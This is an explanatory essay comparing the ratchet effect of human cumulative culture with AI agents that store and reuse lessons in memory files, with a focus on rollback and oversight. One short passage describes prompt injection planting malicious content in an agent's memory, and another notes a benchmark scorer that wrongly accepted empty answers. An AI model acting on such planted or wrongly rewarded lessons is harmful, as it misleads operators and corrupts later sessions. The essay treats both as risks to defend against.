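# The ratchet effect of cumulative culture and the rollback of AI agents' memories

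## The ratchet effect and AI agents with memory

The ratchet effect is the process by which people keep useful innovations and build on them, so that tools, skills and institutions improve over generations. The term belongs to the study of cumulative culture. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues introduced the phrase "cumulative culture" in 1993, while trying to explain why human culture grows more complex over time and the traditions of other animals apparently do not. Some AI systems now do something that looks similar, writing down lessons from their tasks and reusing them weeks later. This raises the question of whether such systems improve as human technology has. It also raises a practical problem, because the people responsible for an AI system may want to undo something it has learned.

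According to Tomasello, each generation takes over the innovations of the one before, keeps the better modifications and drops the worse ones. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* says that what people inherit often goes beyond anything a single generation could have produced. The hammer is an example. The oldest known hammers, from a site near Lake Turkana in Kenya, are hard stones without handles, about 3.3 million years old. By about 30,000 BC, people were tying stones to sticks with leather or sinew, which gave them more control over the blow. Metalworkers in Mesopotamia replaced the stone head with copper, then bronze, then iron. Carpenters' hammers gained a claw for pulling nails.

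Tomasello's ratchet effect means that an innovation survives long enough for someone to improve on it. The metaphor can mislead because a mechanical ratchet turns only one way, and economists use the same phrase for things that are hard to reverse, such as public spending that rises in a crisis and stays high afterwards. Tomasello's claim is weaker. Cultures do lose innovations, as in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example of Tasmania, where complex tools disappeared, probably because of changes in the population. The theory also doesn't imply that people would be unable to get rid of an innovation if they wanted to.

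### Models, agents and their notes

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce sentences, computer code or commands. The result depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that a developer repeatedly adjusts during training to improve the model's predictions. Ordinary use, even a long conversation, doesn't change the weights.

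The context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, does change. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user or the software has added. Its size is limited. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, runs with windows of 200,000 or a million tokens and starts every new session with a fresh one.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Software passes the model's output to a tool such as a command line or a web browser, puts the result back into the context window, and calls the model again until the task is done. For example, a coding agent faced with a failing test can open the relevant file, change a line, run the test again, and try something else if it still fails. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of research on agents with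 lasting state, describes the usual design as episodic, meaning that the agent resets after finishing its task and loses everything it found out.

A memory store lets an agent carry lessons from one task to the next without changing the model's weights. The store consists of files or a database that the agent writes to and reads from across tasks, and a lesson is one entry drawn from a past task. Agents differ in how they write, select and revise lessons, but in every case the store can alter behaviour because the model's output depends on its context as well as its weights. Given weights $W$, a task $x$ and the notes $m$ that the software has loaded, the model draws its answer $y$ from a probability distribution $p_W(y \mid x, m)$. A different $m$ gives a different distribution, even though $W$ is the same.

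Suppose a programmer tells an agent to install packages with pnpm instead of the more common npm. Without a memory store, the correction lasts only until the session ends, and the agent uses npm again in the next one. With a store, the agent saves a note about pnpm, and the software loads it into the next session's context window, which makes the pnpm command the model's most likely output. A new employee uses a good handover file in much the same way but eventually learns its contents, while an agent with fixed weights always needs the notes in its context. If the notes were the only thing that had changed, removing $m$ makes the agent behave as it did on its first day.

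Widely used products work this way. Claude Code, for example, has an auto memory feature, which Anthropic turns on by default for sessions on a user's own machine. The agent saves four kinds of notes: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approved ways of working, the state of ongoing projects, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. An index file lists the notes, and the software loads its first 200 lines, or first 25 kilobytes if that is less, at the start of every conversation. The agent opens the more detailed files when it needs them. All the files are plain text, and the user can edit or delete them. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a note can outlast the transcript that someone might later want to check it against.

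Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a comparable feature. *Memories*, OpenAI's documentation page for it, described it in May 2026 as off by default. Once a user switches it on, the software waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then turns the useful parts into local files containing summaries, lasting entries and supporting evidence from earlier work. Users can read these files, but OpenAI advises them not to rely on editing the files by hand as their main means of control, a rather different approach from Anthropic's.

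### Two separate questions

When people describe an agent with a memory store as a ratchet, they may mean that its stored experience compounds into greater capability, or that nobody can undo what it has accumulated. The two claims need different evidence.

Lessons can be useful without compounding. Ten unrelated tips that each save five minutes on a different kind of task save fifty minutes in total, but an eleventh saves no more time than the first. Experience compounds when earlier lessons make later ones easier to gain or more valuable. The hammer developed this way, since a claw is not much use without a handle to pull on. Similarly, an agent that has noted how to run a project's tests quickly can try more repairs in a day, and so may learn things about the code that it otherwise wouldn't have.

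Reports of large gains therefore don't establish that improvements compound. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the launch announcement for a service on which businesses run their own agents, the Japanese internet company Rakuten credits memory with a 97% cut in first-pass errors. This is a customer's figure in a piece of marketing, and even if it is accurate, one well-chosen note could have produced it by removing a mistake that an agent had been making on almost every run.

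People may want to undo a lesson saved in an agent's memory because it was wrong from the start, has become outdated, or contains something private. An attacker may also have planted it. Anthropic warns customers about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. A successful injection could write malicious content into the memory store, and later sessions would then treat that content as trusted.

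Two invented cases show how much the answers can differ. In the first, an agent maintains a firm's accounting software, and its releases fail for a month until it works out that a certain server must be restarted before each one. It writes this down. Because releases now succeed, the agent goes on to learn how to make them faster. The gain is large and it compounds. But the notes are in one folder that no other system reads, and if the firm deletes the folder, the releases start failing again.

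In the second case, an agent handles letters for a clinic and notes that one patient prefers evening calls because of shifts at a particular factory. The note prevents a few missed calls. The agent then includes it in a weekly summary, a second agent copies the summary into its own store, and a letter that mentions the factory goes out to an insurer. The clinic can easily delete the original note, but the summary, the second agent's copy and the insurer's letter would remain.

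An agent's capability depends on how its notes affect its work, while reversibility depends on where the copies and consequences of those notes have spread. The two are partly connected, because a bad lesson is probably harder to undo selectively when later lessons have built on it. Reversibility has also been studied less. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that the literature concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing, recovering or giving it up.

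### Oversight and rollback

Oversight is the ability of developers, operators or users to inspect, correct and reverse an agent's behaviour. Developers train the model or build the agent, operators deploy it in a business or product, and users give it tasks. One person can have more than one role. For example, a programmer who runs Claude Code on a laptop is both operator and user.

Memory in readable files is fairly easy to inspect and correct, at least while the files are few. Reversing a change is harder. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, as of June 2026, describes a system in its service for businesses that saves a new version of an entry each time the entry changes. An operator can see what changed and when, and can remove sensitive content, such as a leaked password, from an older version. There is no restore command, so the operator must fetch the old version and write its text back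 into the store. The service always keeps recent versions, but older ones may be deleted after 30 days. An operator who discovers after two months that a much-revised entry went wrong early on may find that the good version no longer exists.

For oversight, rollback means returning an agent to an earlier state, and the test is how the agent then behaves, not just what is in its memory store. *ChronoMem* (2026), which describes a version-control system for agent memory, requires the agent to behave after a rollback as if only the restored memory were available, no matter how many interactions it has had since the chosen point.

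Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, make the standard exact by comparing the agent with a twin that never met the information in question. They treat a session as a series of observations $o_1, \dots, o_T$, which include the user's messages, the results of tools and any memory entries that the software loads. Each observation moves the agent from one state to the next:

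$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is everything the running agent carries with it after step $t$, including its working memory and unfinished plans, and $F$ is the combined effect of the model and the software around it. At some step an unwanted item $z$ comes in. Now imagine the same session over again, with $z$ cut out of that one observation and every other observation left as it was. The state that this second run ends in, written $R_T^{-z}$, is the state of the never-exposed twin. A forgetting operation $U$ is exact if it turns the real agent's final state into the twin's:

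$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}$$

Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so even two identical agents will not always give the same answer. For such models, Yao and colleagues relax the condition to let the probability distributions of the two agents' future behaviour differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

A result in the same paper shows why a lighter test fails. The researchers removed a preference that a user had revoked from the text where it first appeared. The agent still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes, but it never printed the forbidden words. The model had already paraphrased the preference in its own summary, which was still there. Anyone who searched the agent's output for the original wording would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

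The choice of twin depends on what the overseer wants to undo. If the aim is to return an agent to its state last Monday, the twin is an agent that has done nothing since Monday, and the rollback removes the week's good lessons as well as the bad ones. If the aim is to remove a single lesson, the twin has been through the same week without that lesson, and the agent should keep everything else it learned. An agent can meet one standard and fail the other. Wiping the whole memory store removes a bad lesson, but the agent then falls well short of a twin that kept the rest.

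In an experiment, researchers can build the twin by rerunning the session without the item. A company whose agent has worked for six months can seldom do that, so it has to judge from indirect signs how closely the rolled-back agent matches the twin.

The twin standard also covers only the agent. Yao and colleagues prove their exact result assuming that the agent has made no lasting changes to the outside world since the item came in. Ding and colleagues require more, because their definition of recoverability includes the decisions that a piece of stored state has affected. Suppose an agent has paid an invoice because of a false lesson about a supplier. Even if its operator rolled it back so thoroughly that no test could distinguish it from its twin, the supplier would still have the money.

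## What stops human culture from slipping back

A useful innovation is lost when its inventor dies unless someone else has learned it. Tomasello's account of cumulative culture is therefore mostly about learning, and why people copy one another more accurately than other animals do. *Cultural learning* (Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner, 1993) sets out the argument in detail.

The ratchet metaphor is older than their article. They write that the accumulation of modifications "is often called" the ratchet effect, and they cite a 1990 publication by Tomasello in the same passage. *Cognitive Prerequisites for Cumulative Culture are Context-Dependent* (Wilks, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2021) also cites that publication for the term, and it appears to be the earliest use in this literature. Even in *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition*, a 1999 book that researchers often cite for the idea, Tomasello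 presents the ratchet effect as a name that others had sometimes given the process.

### Copying the method as well as the result

Animals can learn a lot from each other without copying. A young chimpanzee that follows its mother to a termite mound finds sticks on the ground and holes to poke them into, and may work out the rest alone. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner call learning cultural only when the learner tries to see the task as the other individual sees it.

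They illustrate the difference with an infant who has watched an adult open a jar. An infant who emulates learns only that the jar opens, and opens it in its own way. One who mimics makes the twisting motion without pressing on the lid, because it doesn't know what the twisting is for. One who imitates reproduces the adult's technique and understands its purpose. Children can imitate from an early age. In an experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-olds who had seen an adult switch on a light by touching a panel with the forehead did the same, while no infant in the control group tried it.

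The distinction between imitation and emulation matters because an improvement often lies in the technique. If someone finds a better way of using a tool, an imitator copies it, but an emulator uses whatever method it can devise for itself. In experiments that Tomasello and colleagues describe, chimpanzees and children watched a demonstrator use a tool in one of two ways. The children adopted the method they had seen. The chimpanzees learned that the tool was useful, but used it in the same way whichever demonstration they had watched.

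Accurate copying matters a great deal over many generations. Suppose a technique passes down a single line of learners, and someone improves it about once in twenty generations. If each learner has a 90% chance of picking it up intact, the technique has about a 12% chance of lasting those twenty generations. At 99%, the chance is about 82%.

Tomasello and colleagues argue that imitation alone would support only limited traditions, because learners don't reliably meet skilled practitioners and many skills are hard to pick up by watching. Adults make up for this by teaching. They slow down, simplify the task and point out what matters. From about age four, children can repeat an instructor's guidance to themselves later, when they reach a difficult step. By six or seven, they also learn by collaborating. For example, two children who misunderstand a problem in different ways can reach the right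 answer by arguing about it.

Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, later added a social motive. Children overimitate, copying even the steps that do nothing, because they want to belong to the group that does things that way. They also make rules with one another about how to do things. A practice may therefore survive even when its followers don't understand why it works.

Other researchers disputed the contrast with apes from the start. In a commentary printed with the 1993 article, the primatologist Kim Bard accused Tomasello and colleagues of a double standard. She objected that they drew conclusions about chimpanzees from animals younger than six, and that they discounted what chimpanzees learned through training although human infants receive intensive teaching from birth. The article also reports a result that complicates its own claim, that chimpanzees raised by humans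 did as well as two-year-old children at reproducing both the method and the outcome of unfamiliar actions. Tomasello and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the animals' upbringing, but it still means that the capacity to imitate is not exclusively human. Their explanation of the ratchet then has to rely more on teaching and collaboration.

### Behaviours that individuals can reinvent

A group can also keep a behaviour going without accurate copying, if each new member can work it out. Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Tomasello developed this point in *Ratcheting up the ratchet* (2009). They called the behaviours that individuals of a species could easily invent on their own the species' "zone of latent solutions", and argued that only human culture goes beyond its zone.

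A lost tradition is more likely to return if it falls within the zone. If all the termite-fishing chimpanzees in a forest died, others living near the same mounds might well reinvent the behaviour, because a single animal can probably work it out. Tomasello and colleagues include the steam-driven pile driver in the history of the hammer, and nobody working alone would get there from a hand-held stone. The further a tradition moves beyond what one person could invent, the more its survival depends on each generation learning it from the one before.

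Researchers still disagree about how much of ape culture lies inside the zone. In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) defend the hypothesis that ape culture consists largely or entirely of latent solutions. They acknowledge that, in the predominant view, apes copy the form of at least some behaviours, and some of those forms may depend on copying.

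The idea is harder to test in humans. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) point out in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* that no experiment can find out what one person could invent without any culture, because every participant arrives with a lifetime of it. They would also replace the zone's sharp boundary with a continuous measure, such as the time a naive individual needs to discover the behaviour or the probability of discovering it at all.

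### Four criteria

Researchers have used "cumulative culture" in different senses, and some of their disagreements come from this. Mesoudi and Thornton compared the published definitions and found four requirements that they share:

1. An individual or group produces a new behaviour, or changes an existing one.
2. Others acquire the new version through social learning.
3. The new version improves performance, for example by making a tool sharper or a route shorter.
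4. These steps repeat, so that performance goes on improving.

Much social learning does not lead to cumulative improvement. Meerkat pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters had introduced, but no meerkat then improved on the practice. Fashions in first names spread and change without making the names any better.

Some animals meet all four criteria. In an experiment with homing pigeons by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, one bird learned a route home over twelve flights and then flew it twelve more times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this over five "generations". The final pairs flew shorter routes than birds that had flown alone or with the same partner throughout. Each newcomer apparently learned some of what its partner knew and helped to improve on it.

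The pigeons had only one thing to improve, however, and a straight line home is as short as a route can be. Human technology seems to have no such limit. Mesoudi and Thornton therefore describe five further features, which researchers have found in human culture but not, so far, in other species:

- Later innovations depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic.
- One tradition branches into several, like the bow and the spear-thrower.
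- People combine ideas from separate traditions.
- They turn an old invention to a new purpose, as shipbuilders did when they hung rudders on iron hinges first made for cathedral and castle doors.
- An invention creates new things to improve, as the car did for rubber tyres.

These features are much closer to compounding than the core criteria are. A group can satisfy all four core criteria and still run into diminishing returns. The pigeons' knowledge accumulated, but each improvement left less for the next bird to find. Where inventions can combine, each one adds to the possible combinations, and some mathematical models produce exponential growth in the number of cultural traits. In other models, growth slows because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything.

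### Paper planes and spaghetti towers

In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) reproduced the process in a laboratory. They used transmission chains, in which people join and leave a small group one after another, like very short generations. Ten chains of ten people made paper planes, trying to get them to fly as far as possible. Another ten chains built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, as tall as they could.

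A new person joined every two and a half minutes, watched the others for five minutes, and then had five minutes to build. Participants could talk to each other. The researchers kept every finished plane or tower on display with its measurement beside it. They recorded the best of three throws for each plane and measured a tower only after it had stood for 30 seconds.

The first planes in the chains flew 2.3 metres on average, and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. Average tower height rose from 34 to 53 centimetres. The evidence for towers is weaker, because the first and last towers differed significantly only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that any change will be an improvement. A test across all ten positions showed a clear trend for both tasks. Participants built only once in each chain, so practice at building can't explain the gains.

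People who knew nothing about the experiment rated photographs of the designs for similarity. They judged designs from the same chain to be more alike than designs from different chains, as expected if people were copying. Designs from different chains also became more alike over time, even though the chains had no contact with each other, presumably because some ways of folding a plane work better than others.

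Since participants could watch, talk and inspect old models, the experiment doesn't show which of these preserved their improvements. Wilks and colleagues describe later studies that separated them. In simple building tasks, results improved along a chain of participants even when people saw only their predecessors' finished products. Teaching helped people pass on good techniques for complicated knots, but the finished product was enough for simple ones. Tomasello's emphasis on imitation and teaching therefore seems right only for skills that are hard to work out from the finished product.

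Age also matters. When four- and five-year-olds did a version of the tower task, each seeing the previous child's tower, the towers did not get taller along the chain. In another study, four-year-olds chose tools to carry rice from one place to another. Later children did better than earlier ones only in chains that an experimenter had started with an inefficient method, which suggests that they could discard a bad method but did not improve on a good one.

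Wilks and colleagues then tested whether lasting traces would help. They had 154 children aged three to six search for treasure after watching a puppet search. In one condition the puppet's boxes stayed partly open, so the children could still see which held treasure. In the other, the boxes closed again and the children had to remember. The researchers inferred from each child's choices that a chain of similar children would improve if the boxes stayed open. When the boxes closed, only the older children did better after seeing a more successful search, and performance overall was too poor for improvement over a chain. A physical record can apparently substitute in part for memory.

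### How a population loses a skill

None of these mechanisms guarantees that a skill will last. The best-known example of a culture slipping back is Tasmania. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses this case to develop a mathematical model of cultural loss. People reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and cut them off from Australia, about 200 kilometres to the north. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these, as well as hundreds of specialised tools.

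Archaeologists can follow part of the decline. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there were fifteen, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared. The Tasmanians probably also lost the ability to make warm fitted clothing, which may have depended on the bone tools. Over the same period they made minor improvements to their stone tools.

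Henrich explains the pattern by the number of people who were learning from one another. The model has a population of $N$ learners, each with some level of skill, $z$, at a task such as making bone tools. In every generation all the learners try to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. The average skill then changes from one generation to the next by

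$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in average skill. The number $\alpha$ is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person the learners copy, so it is larger for skills that are harder to learn. The number $\beta$ is a measure of how widely the results vary. The equation includes $\ln N$, the natural logarithm of the population, because a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptionally good learner. The constant 0.577 comes from the average of the Gumbel distribution.

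The two parts of the equation pull in opposite directions. On average, the best of $N$ learners ends up $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)$ above the most common result in that generation. The next generation copies this person, and its most common result falls short by $\alpha$. Average skill rises if the first amount is larger, and falls if the second is. They balance when

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

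For a hard skill, with $\alpha/\beta = 7$, only about one learner in 1,100 does better than the master, and the critical population is $e^{6.423}$, or about 616. In a group of 300, average skill falls by $0.72\beta$ per generation, while in a group of 2,000 it rises by $1.18\beta$. For an easier skill, with $\alpha/\beta = 5$, the critical population is only about 83. A group of 300 would therefore keep improving at the easier skill while losing the harder one, which resembles the Tasmanian record, where stone tools improved and bone tools vanished. A large population can maintain a skill despite fairly inaccurate copying, because someone will probably make up the loss.

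The archaeological evidence is less certain than the equation. Tasmanian sites contain many fish bones until about 5,000 years ago and none after about 3,800 years ago, and most Australian archaeologists conclude that people stopped fishing. Henrich reports a rival explanation, that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, but that wouldn't explain why the later layers contain seal bones without fish bones. Henrich argues that the case doesn't depend on fishing, because the Tasmanians lost or never developed many other technologies.

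Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the explanation more broadly. They argue that Henrich's model, and a later one built on it, link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The effect of population depends considerably, for example, on how skill is distributed among learners. If the population doubles from 500 to 1,000, the expected skill of the best learner rises by about 0.54 standard deviations under Henrich's Gumbel distribution, but by only about 0.2 under a normal distribution. Henrich also assumes that everyone can identify and copy the best practitioner, an advantage that many real learners lack.

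What a group can retain depends on how its members are connected as well as how many there are. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that people in one BaYaka population in Congo collectively knew of 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all. Simulations suggest that such knowledge is safest when everyone is in contact, although this also makes people more alike and leaves fewer different ideas to combine. Splitting people into groups preserves variety, but a very isolated group may lose what it knows. The threshold of 616 is therefore an illustration of how loss could work, not an estimate of how many people a real culture needs. The objections to Henrich's model concern why the Tasmanians lost complex tools, but the disappearance of the bone tools is enough to show that a human ratchet can slip.

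### Three meanings of "ratchet"

Tomasello's ratchet resists accidental loss. People forget things, copy them badly or die before passing them on, and accurate learning keeps these accidents from erasing an innovation. If Henrich is right that the losses in Tasmania were accidental, the ratchet failed there. But it is hard to tell from bones alone whether they were accidental. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted by the idea of eating fish, so their ancestors may have forgotten how to catch fish or decided to stop.

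The economists' ratchet resists deliberate reversal. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), found it in British government spending, which stayed high after wars partly because people had grown used to higher taxes. Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises in the United States leave behind new agencies and a changed view of what government should do. People still know how to run a smaller state, but reversal is difficult because they have come to expect the spending or have an interest in defending it.

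A ratchet can also come from mutual dependence. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a "social ratchet" in which people specialise irreversibly and divide the burden of cultural knowledge among themselves. If one family in a village makes all the nets and another does all the fishing, neither could easily go back to doing both, even if everyone agreed that the old arrangement was better. But if the net-makers die without apprentices, the village can no longer make nets. Such dependence makes it hard to turn back, but it can also make accidental loss more likely.

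Tomasello's account supports only the claim about accidental loss. The mechanisms it relies on are imitation, teaching and collaboration, which pass on whatever a group currently does. If the adults in a community give up a technique and stop teaching it, learners who copy them accurately will not acquire it. This is so even though the 1993 article describes each modification as staying "firmly in place in the group until further modifications are made", which sounds almost irreversible. Tomasello's later work on overimitation and norms suggests that people may cling to familiar practices, so abandoning one could take some effort, but it does not show that they couldn't do it. Mesoudi and Thornton's four criteria address only accumulation, and researchers can apply them to AI agents as well as to people and pigeons.

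## How an agent records and reuses task experience

An agent with a memory store learns by repeating the same steps. It attempts a task, judges the result, draws a lesson from it, saves the lesson, and loads it when a similar task comes up. Designs differ, but *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system simple enough to show each step.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose an agent has to find the most popular search terms in an online shop. It opens the shop's administration pages, navigates them by clicking and typing, and gives an answer. The software keeps a step-by-step record of the attempt, which researchers call a trajectory.

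Next, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. In ReasoningBank this is the same model that did the task, with different instructions that warn it about incomplete work. For example, if the agent never sorted the search terms by number of searches, it has probably failed, however reasonable its answer looks. The judge doesn't have the correct answer. When Ouyang and colleagues checked its judgments on a set of shopping tasks, 72.7% were right.

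The model then turns the trajectory into at most three lessons. After a success, it explains why the approach worked, and after a failure, it looks for the cause and a way to avoid it. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. It should be useful beyond the website it came from. A lesson from the search-term task might be to check how a table is sorted before reporting its top entries.

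The software writes the lessons to a file with the task and the original trajectory. Many systems then consolidate the store by merging new lessons with old ones or deleting entries that no longer hold. ReasoningBank only adds to the file, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure the value of the lessons without the effects of a complicated consolidation method.

To choose lessons for a new task, the software converts the task's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It finds the past task with the closest embedding and adds that task's lessons to the agent's instructions. At every step, the agent has to discuss whether to use each lesson before it acts. Its new attempt then goes to the judge, and the loop repeats.

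Two formulas summarise the process. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, describe how an agent uses its memory. In simplified form, their formula is

$$y = \pi([x; M(x)])$$

Here $x$ is the new task, $M$ is the memory store, and $M(x)$ is the set of entries the software retrieves for this task. The square brackets mean that the software puts the task and the entries together in the context window. The agent, $\pi$, consists of a model with fixed weights and the software that runs it, and $y$ is its output, such as an answer or a click.

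The second formula describes how the store changes:

$$M_{t+1} = G(M_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts tasks. $M_t$ is the store before task $t$, $\tau_t$ is the trajectory of the attempt, and $r_t$ is the feedback on it, which may be a judge's verdict, a test result or a user's correction. $G$ covers distilling, writing and consolidating, and $M_{t+1}$ is the store the agent takes into the next task. The agent produces $\tau_t$ with entries from $M_t$ in its context, so new lessons can build on old ones, but a bad lesson can also lead to more bad lessons.

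### What different systems keep

The simplest designs store raw experience as whole trajectories. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this as the starting point, after which researchers moved on to correcting individual trajectories and then to drawing general rules from many of them. A whole trajectory shows the agent exactly how an earlier attempt worked, but it is long, includes every detour, and may be hard to apply to a different task.

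The Reflexion system keeps condensed experience as written reflections on failure. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested it partly in a text-based simulation of household tasks, where agents often wrongly assumed they had picked up an object. If an agent kept repeating an action with the same result, or took more than 30 actions, the software stopped it. The model then wrote down what had gone wrong and tried the same task again with its last three reflections in the context window. The agent did not carry these reflections over to other tasks.

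Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores its skills as computer code (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). For each task, such as making a stone shovel, the language model GPT-4 writes a short program, which Voyager runs in the game. If the game reports a problem, such as the player needing two more planks, GPT-4 revises the program. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager saves the program in a library, and later programs can call it as a step.

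A format called Agent Skills now serves a similar purpose in products such as Claude Code. According to *EvoSkill* (2026), each skill is a folder that contains an instruction file and sometimes scripts that the agent can run. People still write most skills by hand.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to draw general rules from many tasks. The model compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes on different tasks, and edits a list of rules. A new rule starts with a score of two. The model can vote it up or down as it reads further attempts, and the software deletes the rule when its score reaches zero. The model is instructed to vote against a rule that contradicts or duplicates another, so a contradicted rule disappears only if it keeps losing votes.

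### When a new lesson contradicts an old one

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that saves workflows, or routines that recur in many tasks. After an agent buys dry cat food on a shopping website, for example, a language model extracts a smaller routine for finding a product and replaces "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name. Each step of the routine includes a description of the page, the agent's reasoning and the action it took.

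Suppose a website then moves its export button from the Reports menu to the Settings menu. An agent that follows the old workflow will fail. Agent Workflow Memory learns only from attempts that its judge labels successful, so the failure doesn't change the stored workflows. If the agent finds the button in a later attempt, the system adds a second workflow but keeps the first, and the agent has to choose between them.

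ReasoningBank would record the failure as well, perhaps as a warning about the Reports menu. But the old lesson stays in the file, and by default the agent gets lessons from only one past task, which the software chooses by similarity, regardless of date. If that task dates from before the change, the agent gets the outdated lesson without the warning.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to resolve such conflicts in *Hippo*. Their system runs the agent eight times on each task with the same memory, because in any single attempt the agent may carry out a sound plan badly or reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Hippo's judge therefore looks for successes that happened for the wrong reasons as well as for failures. In WebArena, a collection of working websites for testing agents, some questions have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the scoring software sometimes accepted attempts in which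 the agent had given no answer, so a system that learned from the score alone would treat these attempts as good examples.

The model writes a reflection on each attempt that the judge has flagged. It then compares all eight attempts and proposes a lesson, unless all of them succeeded for good reasons. The software looks up similar lessons in the store, and the model decides what to add and what to delete:

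$$M_{t+1} = (M_t \setminus D_t) \cup A_t$$

The model deletes the set of entries $D_t$, adds the set $A_t$, and keeps the exact wording of every other entry. In Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, $D_t$ is always empty. Hippo deletes an old lesson when a new one replaces it. If both lessons can be right, Hippo writes an entry that states when each applies.

It settles disagreements between reflections on a single task in the same way. In one WebArena task, the agent had to find the customer with the most completed orders. Some reflections recommended adding up the figures in the shop's report on orders per customer, while another recommended filtering the list of orders by status. The report has no status filter, so it may count orders that were never completed. Hippo's lesson was therefore to use the report only for questions about orders of every status.

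The model compares a new lesson only with the old ones that the similarity search finds, so two contradictory lessons could both remain in the store if they seem to be about different things.

### Adding members to a GitLab project

Song and colleagues give an example from WebArena's copy of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent had to create a private project called "planner" and add two people, Abishek and Vinta. It already had some older lessons, but only one of its eight attempts succeeded.

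A page in the new project had a link labeled "Invite team members and collaborators", which opens GitLab's documentation even though it looks like the way to add people. A reflection on a failed attempt recorded this problem and contained advice to use the project's Members page instead, submit the invitation with the intended role, and then check that everyone appeared in the list of members. If names were shortened or nearly identical, the agent was advised to open or search the entries.

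Hippo then compared the attempts to find the mistake that recurred in the failures and the method that worked in the success. The consolidated lesson kept the warning about the link and added instructions for completing the task. The agent should check the project's exact name and visibility, and use the default role if the task doesn't specify one. To avoid unnecessary checks, it should search the list or open an entry only when a name is cut off or ambiguous.

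The agent then loaded the new lesson for each of four similar tasks. It attempted each task eight times and succeeded in all 32 attempts, while an agent without memory failed all 32 of its own. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is still a favourable example. The four tasks were similar enough that they probably contained the same trap. The comparison agent had no memory, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new lesson from that of any older ones. Hippo's judge also had the official result and the reference answer for each WebArena task, whereas an agent working in a company would often have to learn from weaker feedback.

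Another of Hippo's lessons was less reliable. The agent had failed all eight attempts to calculate how much a customer had spent on food, partly because it left out shipping. The resulting lesson was to add a share of the shipping cost for each relevant item. On a question about home decoration, this raised the agent's answer from \$260.69 to the correct \$265.69, and all eight attempts succeeded. On another spending question, the agent loaded the same lesson and failed all eight times, because dividing the shipping equally gave the wrong total.

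### Variation, copying and selection

Agents easily meet the first of Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria for cumulative culture, that new or changed behaviour appears. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so eight attempts with the same notes can take eight different routes. Some of the changes are also directed, because the model reads what went wrong and writes a lesson meant to fix it, as a toolmaker changes a tool for a reason. But all eight attempts come from the same weights, so they may share the same blind spots. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem in Hippo, where one model does the tasks, judges the results and writes the lessons.

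On the second criterion, transmission, a memory store has an advantage over human learners, because software can read a file ten thousand times without changing a character. In Henrich's model of cultural loss, most learners fall short of the person they copy, but the text of a saved lesson doesn't degrade when it is read. Voyager's programs preserve more than the text, because the computer carries out the same instructions every time it runs them.

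When a model summarises a trajectory in a few sentences, it leaves out most of the detail, and Ding and colleagues warn that the missing part may be the exact date or identifier that a later action needs. Each further round of summarising can lose more, as when a skill passes down a line of learners. A version of Hippo that let the model rewrite and merge old entries as new lessons arrived succeeded in 54.6% of WebArena attempts, compared with 70.1% for a version that only added entries. Lost detail may explain some of the difference, although the rewriting version could also delete entries.

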